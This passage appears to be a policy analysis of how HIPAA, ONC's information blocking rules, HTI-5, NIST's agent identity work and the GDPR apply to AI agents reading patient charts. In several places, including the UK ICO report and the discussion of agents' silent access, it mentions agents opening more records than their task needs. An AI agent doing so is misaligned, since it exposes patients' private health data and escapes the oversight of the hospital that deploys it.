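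Despite the delay, someone who wants to challenge a block on an AI agent can still cite ONC's December 2025 answer, because it interprets the existing definition and does not depend on the proposal. The answer is guidance, though, and a court could disagree with it.

### What HTI-5 changed for agents

ONC proposed dropping all 14 privacy and security criteria for certified software, including those for audit logs and authentication, partly because HIPAA already requires such measures. *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) reports that the final rule kept the core privacy and security requirements. This helps hospitals that use AI agents, since few could reconstruct what an agent read if their EHR software did not log it.

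ONC removed the "model card" requirement, under which certified software had to show clinicians information about predictive AI tools, such as their training data. Hospitals will learn less about those tools as a result. But model cards describe how a developer built and tested a model, so they would not have shown hospitals which parts of a chart an agent opens.

In the final rule, ONC also says it expects new products to combine FHIR with newer standards such as MCP, and that it wants future certification to move beyond read-only interfaces. ONC planned to propose its next rule, HTI-6, in November 2026, with further changes to information blocking, according to *OMB Publishes 2026 Unified Agenda Signaling Upcoming Health Privacy and Interoperability Updates* (Canter, 2026). It is unconfirmed whether ONC met that date.

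| Document | What it means for AI | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Stannard's speech, April 2026 | The Security Rule applies to AI as to other technology | A statement by OCR's director, not a rule |
| Security Rule proposal, January 2025 | Inventory and risk analysis of AI software | Proposed; no final version expected before July 2027 |
| Request for information, December 2025 | Asks how HHS can speed up AI in clinical care | Comments received; HHS has described follow-up work |
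| Information blocking answer, December 2025 | Obstructing an AI agent could be information blocking | Published guidance |
| HTI-5, certification changes | Keeps core security criteria and drops model cards | Final; most of it takes effect on 27 December 2026 |
| HTI-5, information blocking changes | Would add autonomous AI to the definitions | Proposed; ONC has deferred a decision |
| HTI-6 | Would revise the information blocking rules | Planned for November 2026; publication unconfirmed |

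### When a duty to share meets a duty to limit

HIPAA permits many disclosures but requires very few. Under the information blocking rules, however, a hospital that HIPAA allows to send a record may need a good reason not to send it.

HIPAA and the information blocking rules are fairly compatible when the minimum necessary standard applies. If an insurer's AI agent requests a patient's whole chart to decide whether to cover a knee scan, HIPAA requires the hospital to make reasonable efforts to limit what it sends. Because the law requires this, withholding the psychiatric notes is not information blocking.

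The case is harder when a cardiology practice's agent requests the same chart to treat the patient and the hospital's gate releases only the heart-related notes. The minimum necessary standard exempts disclosures for treatment, so HIPAA did not require the hospital to hold anything back. Withholding the other notes may be information blocking unless an exception applies. In 2008, HHS told members of exchange networks that they could choose to limit treatment disclosures anyway. That guidance predates the 2016 Cures Act, so a hospital relying on it today would need to check that its limit is not information blocking. The same risk arises if a hospital narrows a request from a patient's own agent.

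Even where HIPAA requires a limit, a hospital may not know exactly where to draw it, because "reasonably necessary" leaves a range of defensible answers. A cautious privacy officer would disclose less, while someone worried about information blocking would disclose more. For a payment request, the safer course is a written protocol that gives reasons for what it includes and that the hospital applies to people and software alike. A rule that slowed down only AI agents would be hard to justify as a privacy measure if a clerk could get the same records by fax.

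The security exception covers measures that an organisation tailors to a specific security risk and applies consistently and without discrimination. A hospital could use it to block an agent that had leaked credentials, but probably not to ban every agent over general worries about them.

Real Time Medical Systems used bots to collect nursing home residents' records from PointClickCare's software, so that it could analyse them for the homes. PointClickCare used unreadable CAPTCHA puzzles to stop the bots. In *Real Time Medical Systems v. PointClickCare* (2025), the US Court of Appeals for the Fourth Circuit upheld a preliminary order against PointClickCare, agreeing that it had probably engaged in information blocking. PointClickCare's arguments about security and the strain on its systems did not persuade the court at that stage. The bots ran fixed scripts, so the court did not have to consider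 software that chooses which records to open.

A hospital that limits its own agent is in a stronger position than PointClickCare was, because it is deciding how its own staff and software use records, and no outside party has made a request. Its EHR vendor has less freedom to restrict agents. If the vendor blocks an outside agent that the hospital has properly authorised, and does so to protect a competing product, that looks like the kind of conduct the Cures Act was meant to stop.

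### NIST's work on agent identity

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has taken up some of the technical questions that HHS has not. In February 2026, its cybersecurity centre published a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. The paper proposed a project to show how organisations could use existing standards to identify agents and control their access. The candidate standards included MCP and OAuth, the authorisation framework that SMART scopes are built on.

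The paper consists mostly of questions. One is how to give an agent the least access it needs when nobody can fully predict its actions. Others are how to link an agent's action to the person who authorised it, and how to keep a reliable record of what the agent did. A hospital that connects an agent to patient charts faces all three. NIST also announced a wider initiative on standards for AI agents that month.

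NIST's guidance is voluntary for hospitals, but it can carry legal weight. The EHR Association notes that HHS's guidance on breaches relies on specific NIST publications to define when PHI is unreadable to outsiders. A 2021 amendment to the HITECH Act also directs HHS, when it sets certain penalties, to consider whether an organisation had recognised security practices in place for the previous year, and practices based on NIST's work can qualify. If NIST eventually publishes a guide to agents' permissions, a hospital that followed it would have concrete evidence to show OCR. But the amendment concerns security, so following the guide would be weaker evidence that the hospital had met the minimum necessary standard.

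### The questions HHS has left open

HHS has not stated whether each of an agent's tool calls must be necessary. The better reading of the current text is that a properly limited role is enough for internal uses, but HHS adopted that text for human employees. HHS could settle the question with a short answer, such as confirming that a hospital may treat an agent as having the role of the employee it serves. It could also decide that software should check whether each call is necessary when it can easily do so.

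A second open question is how the standard applies to an agent's memory. HIPAA defines "use" as sharing, employing, applying, utilising, examining or analysing information inside an organisation. The definition does not include storing information, and HIPAA sets no general limit on how long a hospital may hold PHI. The standard therefore applies when an agent reads a note and again when it retrieves the note from memory for a later task, but it does little to limit storage in between. If an agent read a psychiatric note to help a doctor and recalled it while preparing a bill, the second use would be for payment and would need its own justification. This reading follows from the existing text, though HHS has not confirmed it for agents.

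HHS has never explained whether a clinic should anticipate what an AI agent could infer from patient records when choosing which ones to let it read. Suppose a clinic withholds psychiatric notes from its approvals agent but lets it read the list of prescriptions. If the list includes lithium, the agent could conclude that the patient probably has bipolar disorder without opening any record outside its permissions. A person reading the list could draw the same conclusion, but an agent can do it for every patient in the practice. If the agent writes the conclusion down, the result is probably PHI, since the definition covers information that a provider creates.

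The rules also do not clearly require each agent to have its own identity, because an agent may not count as a "user" under the Security Rule. The software identifiers in HHS's 2025 proposal would only partly fill this gap, because one identifier per product would not necessarily distinguish between separate runs or between agents working together.

Finally, HHS has given little guidance on what counts as "reasonable efforts" for software. Its examples mostly concern staff, and it has not said whether a hospital must buy a pre-execution gate once such gates are cheap, or whether an instruction in a prompt counts as an effort. Tests of agents suggest that an instruction alone is weak protection. OCR could rely on that evidence in a case, but the hospital would then learn what was reasonable only after an investigation had begun.

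### How European and UK law handles the same questions

European and UK data protection law has a broader version of the standard. Article 5(1)(c) of both the EU and UK General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires personal data to be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for the purpose. This principle, known as data minimisation, has no exemption for treatment. It applies to hospitals and to consumer apps, including health apps that patients sign up for directly.

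The GDPR also answers some of the questions HHS has left open. Its definition of processing includes storage, and a separate principle limits how long an organisation may keep data in identifiable form. An organisation therefore needs a justification for as long as it keeps personal data in an agent's memory. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2022 that data can receive the stricter protection for sensitive information if someone could deduce a sensitive fact from it. The case concerned a Lithuanian official's published declaration of interests, in which a partner's name could reveal the official's sexual orientation. By the same reasoning, a list of medicines would be sensitive for what it implies as well as what it states, although health records already have the stricter protection.

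The GDPR does not settle whether each tool call must be necessary. Article 25 requires organisations to ensure that, by default, they process only the personal data necessary for each specific purpose. That favours narrow tools, but much depends on how the organisation words the purpose. "Supporting the patient's care" would justify access to far more data than "checking for a drug interaction".

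In a January 2026 report on agentic AI, the UK's Information Commissioner's Office warned that organisations might define purposes too broadly in order to allow open-ended tasks, and that agents might process more personal information than their task required. It presented the report as early thinking, not formal guidance. Spain's data protection authority published its own document on agents in February. European regulators have thus connected agents with data minimisation in published documents, but HHS appears not to have done the same for the minimum necessary standard.

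### The case for leaving the rules as they are

Some people would leave the rules alone, and Stannard's position on security is the closest to theirs. She treats AI like any other technology, which implies that existing duties are mostly sufficient, though she has not claimed that HIPAA needs no changes for AI.

There is a good argument for relying on HIPAA's existing rules instead of writing new ones for AI agents. HIPAA's duties fall on organisations, so a hospital can't avoid them by handing a task to software. The rules have also remained in use through several changes in technology. When hospitals moved records to the cloud, HHS applied its existing definition of a business associate instead of writing a cloud rule. Detailed requirements for tool calls could be obsolete before organisations had to comply with them. HHS published its Security Rule proposal in January 2025, before most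 hospitals had any experience with agents, and will not finish it before mid-2027.

But the cloud example also shows that general rules can leave specific questions unsettled, since the status of some cloud hosts stayed in dispute until OCR published its 2016 guidance. The EHR Association makes a similar point about the current proposal, arguing that HHS can write technology-neutral rules and still name the standards it has in mind. Supporters of the existing rules could accept guidance on agents without giving up their main argument, since guidance is easier to revise than a regulation.

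### The case for stronger protection

In *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2026), a response to the request for information, the advocacy group EPIC, which is unrelated to the software company Epic, urged HHS to focus on "AI protections for patients and health data, not deregulation" and to give less priority to speeding up adoption.

EPIC's main argument is that AI developers gain from collecting as much personal information as they can, and that each partnership between a hospital and a developer increases the number of people who could expose that information. Removing identifiers does not fully solve this problem. EPIC describes a Google project whose team overlooked jewellery visible in patients' X-rays.

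To address those risks, EPIC (2026) recommends requiring a patient's explicit consent before anyone de-identifies their data to develop an AI system. It also recommends that organisations reassess their de-identification methods, even for data that meets HIPAA's requirements, and that insurers independently test and audit automated decisions.

The research on agents strengthens EPIC's case in a way that EPIC's comments do not mention. If neither the patient nor the supervisor can see an agent's silent access, OCR cannot easily rely on complaints to learn about it.

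However, EPIC reads the existing law too strictly. It cites section 164.502(b) when it writes that organisations using AI may access PHI only when "strictly necessary" for an authorised purpose, but that section requires only reasonable efforts and has several exceptions. EPIC's proposed consent rule concerns the development of AI systems, so it would not address an agent that opens too many notes while preparing a bill. Requiring organisations to log and review agents' reads would be more useful for that problem than requiring another consent form.

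A strict limit could also harm patients if a hospital, fearing penalties, gave its agents too little of the chart. EPIC's comments on the minimum necessary standard do not distinguish treatment from other uses, though EPIC could respond that the strictest limits need not apply to treatment.

### The case for easier sharing

At a November 2026 conference, Kristen Valdes, the founder of b.well, and Lisa Bari welcomed the new Privacy Rule and pressed for simpler identity checks and records that AI can use, according to Health Data Management. Neither appears to have called for an end to the minimum necessary standard, which does not limit patients' access to their own records.

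HHS explained the November 2026 rule partly by saying that existing privacy standards may discourage the coordination of care, GAO reports. Stannard said she was "convinced" that the rule would improve data sharing and coordination (Hughes, 2026, *Updated HIPAA privacy law sets rules for sharing health data with apps*). Thomas Keane, who heads ONC, has described HHS's goal as better access, affordability and impact through technology, including AI.

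The argument is based on the harm that missing information can do. A doctor who notices a gap in a chart can call another hospital, but an agent may answer using only the information it has. Patients with several illnesses see many providers, and a limit that seems sensible for one visit can hide a connection between two visits. Hospitals also tend to be cautious when a rule is vague, so they may withhold information that the standard allows them to disclose.

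For treatment, though, the law already allows most of this wider access, since hospitals can justify giving treating staff and their agents entire charts. Some of the agents' failures in PhysicianBench also came from poor retrieval, which wider access would not have fixed.

The argument is also weak for identifiers, because the agents that retrieved them did not give better clinical answers overall. It is strongest for care coordination by organisations that are not providers. An insurer's nurse who arranges home visits after a heart attack may need nearly the same facts as the patient's cardiologist, but the standard has limited what a hospital may send to the nurse, not to the cardiologist. HHS could ease that limit for disclosures about an individual patient and still require the insurer to restrict what its agents read once the records arrive.
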